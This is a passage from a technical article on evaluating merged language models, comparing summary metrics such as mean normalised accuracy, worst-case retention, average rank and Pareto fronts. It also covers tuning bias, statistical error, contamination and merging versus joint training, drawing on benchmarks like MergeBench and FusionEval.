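It matters more for Llama-3.2-3B, where the published mean rises from 0.375 for single specialists to 0.388 for all five merged. Over the same range, the average refusal rate falls from 47.2% to 39.8% on WildGuardTest and from 40.6% to 35.6% on HarmBench. The published mean for pairs is 0.386, slightly below that of the five-model merge. With the refusal rates counted once, the mean is 0.342 for pairs and 0.337 for the merge of five, so the larger merge is slightly worse.

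The Gemma-2-2B figures in the same summary use a different set of columns, with refusal rates but no harm rates. Its merge of five averages 0.507, higher than the 0.469 for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. On the eight ability tests alone, Gemma averages 0.420 and Llama 0.454, so Gemma's higher overall average comes entirely from its high refusal rates.

Choosing a merge by its twelve-column average would also give a poor result on safety. Among the 26 Llama-3.1-8B merges, the merge of the coding, mathematics and instruction-following specialists has the highest average, 0.486, but it contains no safety specialist and refuses 34.7% of HarmBench prompts. If the average counts each refusal rate once and omits the harm rates, the merge of the coding, instruction-following and safety specialists has the highest average, and it refuses 83.4% of those prompts.

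### What MergeBench's averages leave out

MergeBench (He et al.) reports scores for each of the five categories on all eight base models, and these often support different conclusions from the averages. On the pretrained Gemma-2-9B, RegMean and Fisher merging both have a normalised average of about 89%.

| Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multilingual | Coding | Safety | Mean score |
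|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 33.8% | 59.9% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 84.4% | 54.5% |
| Fisher merging | 27.5% | 48.2% | 58.8% | 56.6% | 81.7% | 54.5% |

Someone who needs a programming assistant would lose 17 points by choosing RegMean, and someone who needs help with mathematics would lose 12 by choosing Fisher merging. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fisher merging has a normalised average of 80.3%, but it follows all the instructions in only 5.2% of IFEval prompts, compared with 37.3% for the best merge on that base model.

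The way the benchmark forms its averages helps to explain such results. He and colleagues define the normalised score as the mean of the five ratios. But for every method on Llama-3.1-8B, the published figure is about 1.74 times the mean raw score, and the other base models have constant multipliers of their own. A mean of ratios wouldn't behave like that, because the methods have such different strengths. The published figures instead look like a ratio of averages:

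(m₁ + … + m₅) / (s₁ + … + s₅)

This is a weighted mean of the ratios in which each skill's weight is proportional to its specialist's score. A skill whose specialist scores 80% counts twice as much as one whose specialist scores 40%. The formula therefore doesn't correct for difficulty, which was the reason for normalising. Within one base model, it ranks methods exactly as their raw averages do. A merge can lose nearly all of a low-scoring skill, such as instruction following on a pretrained base, with little effect on the total.

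Category scores also let readers catch mistakes. RegMean's published mean on Gemma-2-2B is 40.6%, tied with Localize-and-Stitch for the highest, but its five category scores average 37.8%. If the category scores are right, RegMean ranks fourth.

Readers can't calculate worst-case retention from the category scores because the paper omits the specialists' own scores. Each category score also combines several benchmarks, so a model with a high safety score may still refuse harmless questions.

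### Worst-case retention

The simplest remedy is to report the lowest ratio:

worst-case retention = min(m₁/s₁, …, mₙ/sₙ)

Worst-case retention immediately shows DELLA's loss of tool use, but as the only criterion for choosing a model it can be worse than an average score. On Qwen3-4B, the plain average of the specialists has a worst-case retention of 0.512, compared with 0.472 for task arithmetic. That advantage comes entirely from a 2.7 percentage point difference on the tool-use test, where both models do little better than specialists that never trained on tool use. But on AIME 2025, task arithmetic scores 67.1% and the plain average scores 35.6%.

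Attempts to repair a merge show the same tension. Cai and colleagues applied Surgery, which trains small correction modules to bring a merged model's internal activations closer to those of its specialists. On the 8B task arithmetic merge, it raised worst-case retention by 0.042 but lowered the mean by 0.068. Few users would want the resulting trade, in which tool use improved from 31.5% to 34.3% but the AIME 2025 score fell from 68.1% to 60.0%.

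Worst-case retention should also be reported with the name of the skill it comes from. To test what happens when specialists become available one at a time, Cai and colleagues started with the instruction-following specialist for Qwen3-4B and added mathematics, science, code and tool use in turn. With TIES, the final model had a lower mean than merging all five at once (0.642 compared with 0.819) but higher worst-case retention (0.495 compared with 0.454). The worst case was tool use when all five were merged at once, and mathematics when they were added in turn. Merging all at once gave 30.0% on tool use. Adding them in turn raised this to 50.7% but reduced the AIME 2025 score to 33.3%, about half of the mathematics specialist's score.

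Worst cases from different base models are hard to compare because each base model has a different floor. DELLA's worst case is 0.471 on Qwen3-4B and 0.114 on Llama-3.2-3B, but it kept almost no trained tool use on either. Adding benchmarks can lower a minimum but never raise it, so figures from suites of different sizes aren't comparable either.

### Average rank and Arrow's theorem

Ranking avoids the question of how to scale the scores. On each benchmark the best model gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and the summary is the mean of a model's ranks:

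average rank = (rank₁ + … + rankₙ) / n

Among the twelve Qwen3-8B models in FusionEval, DELLA and dataless Localize-and-Stitch tie for first place with an average rank of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for MOPD. Average rank does not reflect the size of the differences between models. DELLA is 29 points behind MOPD on tool use but ranks only four places lower, because few models score between them. On IFEval, it is about eight points behind and ranks eight places lower.

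A more surprising flaw of average rank is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Without TIES, Localize-and-Stitch is ahead of DELLA, with an average rank of 3.125 against 3.25. If AdaMerging is left out instead, DELLA is ahead, with 3.25 against 3.375. The two models' scores are the same in both comparisons, and neither TIES nor AdaMerging was a contender for first place.

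This is an instance of a general result in voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. The rule should work for any set of rankings, rank A above B if every voter does, and not let a single voter dictate the outcome. It should also order A and B based only on how voters rank those two. Average rank violates this last condition.

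In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt apply this theory to machine learning, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They distinguish benchmarks that combine rankings, to which Arrow's theorem applies, from those that combine numerical scores. The theorem does not apply to averages of scores because they use more information than the rankings, but averaging requires deciding how much a point on one test should count relative to a point on another. In the ordinary mean of ratios, the specialists' scores determine this weighting, which is why changing the reference could reverse the order of task arithmetic and MOPD.

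Zhang and Hardt also found that the more model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant, such as adding weak models or rescaling a task. Suites for merged models are likely to be especially unstable, because their designers choose skills that interfere with one another in order to measure those differences.

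### Keeping the trade-off visible

A Pareto front compares models without ranking them in a single order. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every benchmark and better on at least one, and the front consists of the models that no other model dominates. Whatever the user's priorities, there is no reason on these measurements to choose a dominated model over one that dominates it.

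With many benchmarks, the front excludes few models. Eight of the twelve Qwen3-8B models are on it. Even the plain-average model is on it, despite a mean of 0.778, because no other model matches it on science, instruction following and all the other benchmarks at once. With only two measures, the mean and the worst case, the front shrinks to DELLA, Localize-and-Stitch and MOPD, which are few enough to examine benchmark by benchmark.

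Hypervolume turns a front into a number. Take tool-use retention as one axis and the mean of the other seven ratios as the second:

| Model | Other seven benchmarks | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| DELLA | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Dataless Localize-and-Stitch | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| MOPD | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Each model defines a rectangle with one corner at zero and the opposite corner at the model's results. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. MOPD covers 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941. Localize-and-Stitch extends further along the first axis, which adds (1.03 − 0.95) × 0.58 = 0.046, and DELLA extends further still, which adds (1.05 − 1.03) × 0.56 = 0.011, for a total of 0.998. With more than two skills, volumes replace areas.

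Hypervolume is most useful for comparing families of merges, such as all the models that two methods can produce over a range of merging coefficients. For a single model, it is the product of the scores, so it ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean. It also depends on the starting corner. MOPD's rectangle is 1.6 times the size of DELLA's when the corner is at zero, but about four times the size when the corner is set to 0.44 for tool use, the level that the specialists for other skills already reach.

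### Weights and minimum levels

Someone who knows how a model will be used can give each skill a weight:

weighted score = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, with weights that add up to 1

Here r is the ratio for each benchmark. Suppose tool use gets a weight w and the other seven benchmarks share the rest equally. DELLA scores higher than MOPD when w is below about 19%, and lower above that. The ordinary mean gives tool use a weight of 12.5%, so it ranks DELLA higher. MOPD is therefore the better choice for an assistant that calls software in a third of its tasks, and DELLA is better for a mathematics tutor.

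For this purpose, raw scores are often easier to interpret than ratios. If the tests resemble the real requests and the weights match their frequency, the weighted raw score estimates the share of requests the model will handle correctly. With raw scores, the break-even weight for tool use is about 15%.

Weights work badly for safety because a large enough gain in mathematics can always make up for more help with dangerous requests. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum safety level, discarding every merge below it, and picking the best of the rest by some other measure. The following choices result from applying this method to Wang and colleagues' 26 Llama-3.1-8B merges, with HarmBench refusals as the safety measure and the mean of the eight ability tests as the other.

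| Minimum refusal rate | Best merge | HarmBench refusals | MATH-500 | Mean of eight ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coding, mathematics, instruction following | 34.7% | 38.8% | 47.9% |
| 50% | Coding, mathematics, safety | 53.8% | 31.6% | 44.8% |
| 80% | Coding, instruction following, safety | 83.4% | 11.6% | 41.8% |

Raising the minimum HarmBench refusal rate from 50% to 80% lowers the mean by only three points, but it excludes the mathematics specialist and cuts the MATH-500 score by almost two-thirds. The mean hides this loss too, so a user who needs mathematics should set a second minimum for it. No merge in the group refuses at least 80% of HarmBench prompts and also solves at least 20% of MATH-500.

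A minimum refusal rate also needs to be paired with a limit on how often the model refuses harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues' results don't include a separate rate for these refusals.

### The case for one number

Researchers keep reporting a single average for good reasons. Tuning a merging method means comparing many candidates (30 each for TIES and DARE in both MergeBench and FusionEval), and an automatic search needs a way to choose the best one. Leaderboards also need a way to rank models. An average over many tests is easy to remember, and luck on any one test affects it less than it affects a worst-case score.

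A search can still choose a merge automatically without relying on the average alone. For example, it can take the highest mean among merges that keep at least 60% of every specialist's score. Unlike ranking by average, this rule can reject every merge. On Qwen3-8B, none of the nine merging methods in FusionEval's main comparison meets the 60% minimum, so a developer using the rule would know to consider distillation, a separate tool-use model or a different set of specialists.

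A leaderboard can keep a default ranking if it publishes the score of every merged model, specialist and base model on every benchmark, so that readers with other priorities can calculate their own. In their survey of model fusion, Cai and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks report retention for each capability and the loss on the worst task. But they compare merging methods using MergeBench's raw averages on Llama-3.1-8B, where RegMean (46.3%) falls between TIES (46.8%) and DARE (45.2%). In the category scores behind those averages, RegMean refuses more harmful requests than either, with a safety score of 67.8% against 61.9% for TIES and 55.4% for DARE.

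People who merge whatever models they can find need to know how much results vary between merges, as well as between skills. Hitit and colleagues therefore report how likely a merge is to beat its base model, alongside its gain over the best single fine-tuned model. Someone who can try only one merge may be better off with a method that performs slightly worse on average but is much less likely to make the model worse. However, Hitit and colleagues judge whether a merge beats its base model by its average over 16 benchmarks, so a merge can count as a success even if it loses one of its skills.

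## Tuning, test-set size and chance differences

Most merging methods have settings, such as the merging coefficient or the share of weight changes to keep, and researchers usually report the merged model that does best on validation data. The published score therefore depends partly on how many settings they tried, which validation questions they used, and luck.

The number of candidates varies a lot between methods. A zero in the table means the method ran with fixed settings, and a dash means the benchmark's main search didn't include it.

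| Method | MergeBench | FusionEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 0 | – |
| Dataless Localize-and-Stitch | 5 | 0 |
| AdaMerging | – | 3 |
| RegMean | 5 | 6 |
| Fisher merging | 0 | 6 |
| Task arithmetic | 10 | 10 |
| TIES | 30 | 30 |
| DARE | 30 | 30 |
| DELLA | – | 30 |
| Consensus TA | 35 | – |

Skipping the search can also bias a comparison, because a poor fixed setting can make a good method perform badly. RegMean often did badly with the value its inventors recommend when He and colleagues tested it, so they tuned that value. Hitit and colleagues gave each method one setting throughout their study of public models. For TIES, they multiplied the average of the trimmed changes by 0.1, which keeps the merged model very close to the base model whichever models are merged. This may be why TIES neither gained nor lost much in their results.

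### Tuning on substitute tasks

Most of MergeBench's tests have no separate validation questions, so He and colleagues tuned on other tasks that resemble them.

| Skill | Task used for tuning |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | Prompts similar to IFEval's |
| Mathematics | Science and mathematics questions from MMLU |
| Coding | CoNaLa, short pieces of code paired with descriptions, from the programming site Stack Overflow |
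| Multilingual | LAMBADA, predicting a word from a long passage |
| Safety | WildJailbreak |

The multilingual substitute is the weakest. LAMBADA is an English test, and although translated versions exist, the paper cites only the original. The English version can detect a merge that has damaged the model's general command of language, but it can't show whether one coefficient preserves more French than another. Tuning on it could even lead to the wrong coefficient. In *BYOL*'s merges, English and Chichewa did best at different coefficients, so tuning on English alone would have selected a model that was worse at Chichewa. The effect on MergeBench's published scores is probably small, since its multilingual tests barely respond to merging.

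The mathematics substitute is multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K and MATH require a written solution. A merged model that can no longer carry a calculation through ten steps may still recognise the right option. The substitute's questions also overlap with MergeBench's multilingual test, which consists partly of translated MMLU questions. Unless the team excluded its tuning questions from that test, it chose settings using English versions of some of the test's questions.

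WildJailbreak has a different problem, because the safety specialists trained on it. A merge that copies more of the safety specialist will do well on familiar jailbreaks but may not refuse new ones. The paper doesn't specify whether the team held back part of the dataset for tuning.

### What the tuning objective gives up

When skills compete, the rule for choosing a setting also determines which skill loses. Cai and colleagues compared four settings of Fisher merging on Qwen3-4B. Compared with the first, the other three did better on tool use but worse on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. On the full tool-use test, the Fisher merge in their main results scored 45.1% and another candidate scored 57.9%. Someone who needed an assistant to call software would have picked the higher-scoring candidate and got a different impression of what Fisher merging can preserve.

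FusionEval's tuning questions come from five of its eight benchmarks. Two of the five are AIME mathematics exams, and none tests science. The paper doesn't say how the team used the five scores to choose settings. If they took a plain mean, mathematics made up two-fifths of the objective and science was left out. He and colleagues don't explain how they combined their five substitute scores either. With a plain mean, a skill whose validation score hardly changes between settings has almost no effect on the choice, however much it matters to users.

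### Choosing settings on the test questions

The substitute tasks at least keep tuning mostly separate from testing. FusionEval tunes on a small set of questions from its own tests: all 30 from each AIME paper, 20 from LiveCodeBench, 20 from IFEval and 51 from the tool-use benchmark, with one answer to each. Cai and colleagues state that their full evaluation is therefore not an independent held-out test.

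The bias comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. At typical scores for these merges, the mean of the five small tests has a standard error of about four points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score.) Suppose that all the candidates are in fact equally good and their errors are independent. The winner's tuning score will then exceed its true level by an average of

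- 0 points with one candidate,
- 4.7 points with five,
- 6.2 points with ten,
- 8.2 points with thirty.

Merging methods with more settings to try have more chances to score well by chance. The resulting inflation in their best scores will be smaller than if each setting's result were independent, because models merged with similar settings tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

Any advantage the winning setting gained by luck would disappear on new questions, but some of it remains on reused ones. The full evaluation generates new answers, which removes the luck of a single attempt, but a setting that happens to suit those 30 AIME problems will suit them again. The bias should therefore be largest in mathematics, where FusionEval reuses every question, and tiny in tool use, where it reuses 51 of 4,441.

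In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models trained by reinforcement learning and found gains on a familiar test that disappeared on a newer one. Two of the models were built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. On AIME 2024, the base model scored 20.7% and the two trained models scored 30.7% and 28.0%. On AIME 2025, the base model scored 8.7% and the trained models scored 7.8% and 8.8%. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, though AIME 2025 was also harder for these models.

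Extra tuning does not appear to determine the overall ranking of merging methods. Localize-and-Stitch ranks first in MergeBench without tuning, while DARE, tuned over 30 candidates, has a mean score of 83.1%, the same as plain averaging. The bias from extra tuning matters more when two methods have similar scores.

### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

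standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval.

The merge of five Llama-3.1-8B specialists by Wang and colleagues scored 42.1% on HumanEval+, which has 164 problems. The standard error is √(0.421 × 0.579 / 164) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. The coding specialist's 54.3% has almost the same error. Normalised accuracy inherits both. For a ratio of two independent scores, the relative errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

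0.775 × √((0.039/0.421)² + (0.039/0.543)²) ≈ 0.09

The merge's normalised accuracy on this test is therefore 78%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 95%. The merge could have kept most of the skill or lost more than a third of it.

### Comparing models on the same problems

The two errors aren't independent, because both models were tested on the same 164 problems. If the sample contained many hard problems, both scores would be lower. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by using only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't.

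The merged model solved 69 problems and the specialist solved 89. Suppose the specialist alone solved 30 and the merged model alone solved 10. The difference is 20 problems, or 12.2 points, but its standard error is 3.7 points instead of the 5.5 that the unpaired formula gives. The standard error of the ratio falls from 0.09 to about 0.06. This paired calculation needs results for each problem, which papers on merging rarely report.

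Readers who have only the published scores can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025). Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Multiplying one model's standard error by 1.96 therefore gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the usual 5% level. The figures here assume accuracy near 50% and one answer per question.

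| Test | Questions | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 7.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 5.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,320 | 2.7 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.4 |

A study would miss a true difference of exactly this size about half the time. Miller calculates that, under fairly favourable assumptions, a benchmark needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five.

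Some of the interference results look weaker by this standard. Removing the mathematics specialist from Wang and colleagues' five-model merge lowered its HumanEval+ score by 6.1 points, which could be chance. The 14.7-point drop from adding the multilingual specialist to the coding specialist is almost certainly too large to be chance.

Translated tests have fewer independent questions than their size implies. MergeBench's translated ARC probably repeats about 2,600 questions in four languages, so a model that doesn't know a scientific fact will tend to get the same question wrong in all four. Miller treats all versions of a question as one cluster when calculating the standard error. On MGSM, which has the same 250 problems in each of ten languages, the standard error was 1.62 points with clustering and 0.86 without it. For a score near 41% on translated ARC, the ordinary formula gives a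 standard error of 0.5 points, but the true one could be as high as 1.0.

### Why 30 problems need repeated runs

A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The variance of its score (the square of the standard error) therefore comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, and repeating the test reduces only the variance from the answers.

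Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs and recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. In their later tests of more than 30 models, the spread was mostly between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and under 2 on MATH-500. Averaging over eight answers per problem didn't remove the variation in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), where AIME 2024 scores still had a standard deviation of about 2 to 6 points.

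FusionEval's final scores average 16 answers per AIME problem. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, and the variance with K answers per problem is (1 + 2/K)/3 of the variance with one. For 30 problems, 16 answers each would cut the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.6. Even unlimited answers would leave it at 5.3, because the test would still have only 30 problems. Comparing two merges problem by problem on the same test helps reduce this remaining error in the difference between their scores.

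Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn randomness that averaging repeated answers would remove into differences between questions, which that averaging can't remove. A low temperature also makes repeated answers nearly useless. FusionEval, for example, scores two answers to each IFBench prompt at a temperature of zero, so the second will usually match the first.

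### Which published rankings hold up

MergeBench reports an average normalised accuracy of 89.7% for Localize-and-Stitch and 89.1% for its dataless variant. It gives no error bars, but the results on its eight base models allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The table shows Localize-and-Stitch's average lead over four other methods, with a standard error based on how much the lead varies between base models.

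| Compared with | Average lead | Standard error | Base models on which it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataless Localize-and-Stitch | 0.6 points | 1.1 | 5 of 8 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.5 | 1.3 | 7 of 8 |
| Plain average | 6.6 | 2.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Fisher merging | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8 of 8 |

The order of the top two methods is undecided. Localize-and-Stitch leads the dataless variant only because it is 6.3 points ahead on Llama-3.2-3B, and without that base model the dataless variant would come first. The evidence that Localize-and-Stitch beats task arithmetic is suggestive, and its leads over the last two methods are well supported. The eight base models are a small sample and, because they come from only two families, are not fully independent, so even these error estimates are probably too low.

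FusionEval compares two nearly identical merges, which gives an unplanned estimate of the noise in its scores. On Qwen3-8B, the best coefficient it found was 0.3 for both task arithmetic and DARE, with DARE also deleting 10% of the weight changes. Because DARE rescales the changes it keeps, the two merges have the same expected weights and differ only by a small random disturbance. Yet task arithmetic scores 4.0 points higher on LiveCodeBench v6 and 4.6 higher on IFBench, and its mean normalised accuracy is 0.961 against DARE's 0.941. On Qwen3-4B, where DARE deleted 20%, the means are 0.908 and 0.890. Task arithmetic is ahead on both models, so the deletions may also do slight harm.

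A gap of 0.02 between two means is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Task arithmetic's lead over MOPD on Qwen3-4B, 0.908 to 0.899, is about half that size. MOPD's 35-point lead on tool use is much stronger evidence, because the standard error of a score on 4,441 questions is under one point.

Noise biases worst-case retention downward, because the lowest of several noisy ratios tends to be one that chance lowered. If a merge truly kept 90% of every skill on eight benchmarks, and each ratio had an independent standard error of 0.06, the lowest measured ratio would average about 0.81. Noise could therefore easily produce a worst case of 0.8 on small tests, but it can't explain the losses of half or more that FusionEval found in tool use.

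### Seeds, prompts and software

None of these errors accounts for variation between training runs. A specialist's weights depend partly on a random seed, which sets the order of the examples and, in LoRA training, some of the starting values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining with different seeds moved scores about twice as much as the usual sampling error suggests. The effect depends on the test. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds for one 3-billion-parameter model was about 0.3 points on GSM8K and 1.9 to 3.3 on the AIME papers. Sida Wang found that models differing only in their seed produced more statistically significant differences than chance predicts on one question-answering test and fewer on HellaSwag.

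MergeBench and FusionEval compare methods on one set of specialists per base model. The comparison is fair because every method starts from the same weights, but it can't show whether a second set trained by the same recipe would merge the same way. Hitit and colleagues partly address this by merging random subsets of models. They used the same subsets for every method, so the comparison is paired.

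Test software and hardware can change a model's score as much as merging does. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored one 7-billion-parameter model at 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, using the same hardware and sampling settings. Another model scored 26.6% with both programs. Moving a model between computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. Instruction-tuned models also did worse when the prompt left out the chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the reply. Short limits on answer length cut off unfinished solutions.

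This can make normalised accuracy misleading. If a paper used the first model's 22.2% as the specialist's score and measured 17.7% with its own program, it would report that the model kept 80% of its skill, even though its weights had not changed. Researchers therefore need to retest the specialists with the same prompts and software as the merge instead of copying published scores.

### Test questions in the training data

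A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions, which researchers call contamination. In a merging study, the effect depends on which training data contained them. If they were in the base model's pretraining data, the base model, the specialists and the merge may all reproduce some memorised answers, and the merge will seem to keep more skill than it does. If they were only in one specialist's fine-tuning data, that specialist's score is inflated, and a merge that loses the memorised answers will seem to have lost a skill.

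FusionEval's exact-match check can't rule out either kind of leak, and He and colleagues describe no such check for MergeBench.

Newer questions offer a partial test for contamination. AIME 2025 took place after Meta had released Llama 3.2, so its questions can't have been in that base model's pretraining data. FusionEval's Llama mathematics specialist scores 32.2% on the 2024 exam and 31.2% on the 2025 one, which shows no sign that it had memorized the older questions. The Qwen3 specialists score six to seven points higher on the 2024 exam. Contamination could cause such a gap, but so could chance, because the exams contain different problems and their scores can't be compared in pairs.

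Changing the numbers in a problem is a more direct check because it makes a memorised answer wrong. *VAR-MATH* (2025) does this for 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, producing 126 variants, and model scores varied less on the variants than on the originals. Variants of the same problem form a cluster, so the 126 variants provide less information than 126 separate problems would. If a specialist's score drops on the variants and the merge's doesn't, the merge probably lost memorised answers rather than mathematical skill.

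## Comparison with joint training, loss of general knowledge, and cost

A merged model that matched all five of its specialists might still not have been worth making, because the same data could have trained a single model. He and colleagues point out that training several specialists takes about as much computing as training one model on their combined data. A team that has the data but not yet the specialists therefore saves little computing by merging, so it needs to know which approach gives the better model, both in the target skills and in everything else the base model could do.

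### Joint fine-tuning on the same data

In MergeBench, jointly trained models generally do better than merges on the five target categories, particularly when the skills don't conflict and the data can be mixed in balanced proportions. The joint models often do worse than merges outside those categories. The paper gives no exact figures for either difference because its score tables cover only the merges.

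Balancing the data for joint training can be difficult. If a team pooled MergeBench's training sets, 57% of the examples would be mathematics and about half a percent would be multilingual. Testing other proportions requires retraining the joint model, whereas changing a merging coefficient takes minutes. For this reason, He and colleagues still see a clear use for merging in multilingual models and in safety training.

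Wang and colleagues compare merging with joint fine-tuning by loss and conclude that merging comes close for a negligible amount of GPU time. Merging nine specialists took 30 to 48 seconds on their smallest model and 38 to 49 minutes on the 72-billion-parameter one. These times leave out the training of the specialists, which together were trained on about 236,000 examples for two passes, as a joint model would have been. Merging therefore saves GPU time only for someone who already has the specialists. Loss is also a lenient measure here, because on the Llama models' benchmark tests, scores levelled off after about three specialists, while loss kept falling noticeably up to five or six.

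FusionEval's results look quite different from MergeBench's. The table compares FusionEval's joint model, trained on 70% of each specialist's data, with the task arithmetic merge on Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Specialist | Task arithmetic | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.4% | 67.5% | 49.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.4% | 67.1% | 47.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 44.4% | 48.2% | 33.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 41.6% | 42.2% | 31.5% |
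| GPQA Diamond | 51.9% | 51.4% | 30.9% |
| IFEval | 86.0% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| IFBench | 38.6% | 37.8% | 27.8% |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 66.0% | 31.1% | 63.7% |

The merged model scores higher than the jointly trained model on seven of the eight benchmarks, often by a wide margin, but trails it by more than 32 points on the eighth, which tests tool use. The pattern is the same on Qwen3-8B. One network can evidently learn tool use alongside the other skills, so the merged model's failure at tool use is due to merging.

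The joint model's poor results in mathematics and science are harder to interpret. Having 30% less data seems unlikely to explain a 21-point deficit in science. Cai and colleagues' published list of tuning searches doesn't include one for the joint model's data mixture, so a better mixture might have closed some of the gap. The comparison shows that merging can beat an untuned joint model, which is a weaker result than beating a well-tuned one.

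### Specialists trained by reinforcement learning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) offers the fairest comparison so far, using reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14 million examples covering many skills. They then trained five specialists from this model, for 400 steps each, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They also trained one joint model from it for 1,000 steps on a mixture of the same data. They tested the models on FusionEval's eight benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

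| Model | Mean score | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 48.0% | 0 |
| Five specialists, each on its own tests | 60.2% | 15,779 |
| Plain average | 53.7% | 15,779 |
| TIES | 61.0% | 15,779 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 61.6% | 17,230 |
| Joint training | 61.2% | 10,051 |

TIES, distillation and joint training scored within 0.6 points of one another, and all three beat the specialists' average score. Joint training used 58% as much GPU time as distillation and 64% as much as training the specialists for a TIES merge. Merging by plain averaging kept less than half of the specialists' gain, so the merging method still matters.

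Tool use survives merging here, although FusionEval's merges lost it with the same pretrained model and the same test. The TIES merge scores 61.7% on BFCLv3, compared with 59.1% for the tool-use specialist. Tool use probably survived because all five specialists started from a model that could already call functions and scored 50.1%. FusionEval's specialists started from the pretrained model, and four of the five never trained on tool use. The starting model's skill doesn't fully explain the merge's score, because the merge gained 11.7 points over that model while the specialist gained 9.1.

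The specialists' weight changes also seem to conflict less than one might expect. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, reinforcement learning noticeably changed about 30% of the weights. Of the weights changed in at least one of two specialists, 45% to 48% were changed in both, compared with 18% for random sets of the same size. On these shared weights, the two specialists' changes pointed slightly in the same direction on average.

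The paper also compares the approaches on what it calls a similar budget. Five specialists trained for 200 steps each and then merged score 57.0%, about four points below the joint model. Both approaches use 1,000 steps in total, but their computing time differs. If every step took as long as in the full runs, the five short runs would need about 7,900 GPU-hours, and the joint run used 27% more. The result still favours joint training, but less strongly than it would if the computing time were equal.

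Joint training did much worse on a test of whether models can judge their own reasoning. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether that reasoning was enough to support a correct answer. The starting model averaged 83.3%, the weight merge 82.3% and the joint model 58.1%. On instruction-following questions, the joint model scored 27.5%. The researchers conclude that joint training damages a model's ability to check its work. But they used only one prompt and counted any response without a readable verdict as a "no", so some of the drop may be another format failure.

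### What merged models forget

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that nobody meant to change, such as answering factual questions. MergeBench tests for this loss, called forgetting, with six benchmarks that no specialist trained for:

- MMLU, for general knowledge
- TriviaQA and SQuADv2, for reading comprehension
- CoQA and PubMedQA, for conversational and biomedical questions
- the WMT 2014 test of translation from French to English

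Each merged model's scores are divided by its base model's, so 100% means no loss on average. The next table shows these results alongside normalised accuracy on the five target categories, both averaged over the eight base models.

| Method | Target categories | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Stitch | **89.7%** | 87.8% |
| Dataless Localize-and-Stitch | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Consensus TA | 87.6% | 89.8% |
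| Task arithmetic | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| RegMean | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| TIES | 84.8% | **91.7%** |
| Plain average | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| DARE | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| Fisher merging | 83.0% | 85.7% |

Localize-and-Stitch drops from first place to a tie for sixth, while plain averaging rises from near the bottom to second. Only TIES and the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch are on the Pareto front. Plain averaging isn't on it because TIES does slightly better on both measures.

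He et al. attribute the differences to how far each method moves the weights from the base model. Plain averaging of five specialists uses a coefficient of 0.2. Task arithmetic usually needs a larger coefficient to do well on the target categories, and the merged model loses more general ability. TIES and Localize-and-Stitch leave many weights unchanged, which also helps preserve general ability. DARE also deletes weight changes, but it does so at random and preserves less general ability.

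A high score for general abilities can mean that a merge changed the base model very little, because the unchanged base model would score 100%. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, TIES keeps 97.7% of general ability but only 63.0% of the specialists' performance. This trade-off is not inevitable, since RegMean keeps 97.8% of general ability and 80.7% of the specialists' performance on the same base model.

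Forgetting is much worse on MergeBench's larger models. These are the averages over all nine methods:

| Family and version | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
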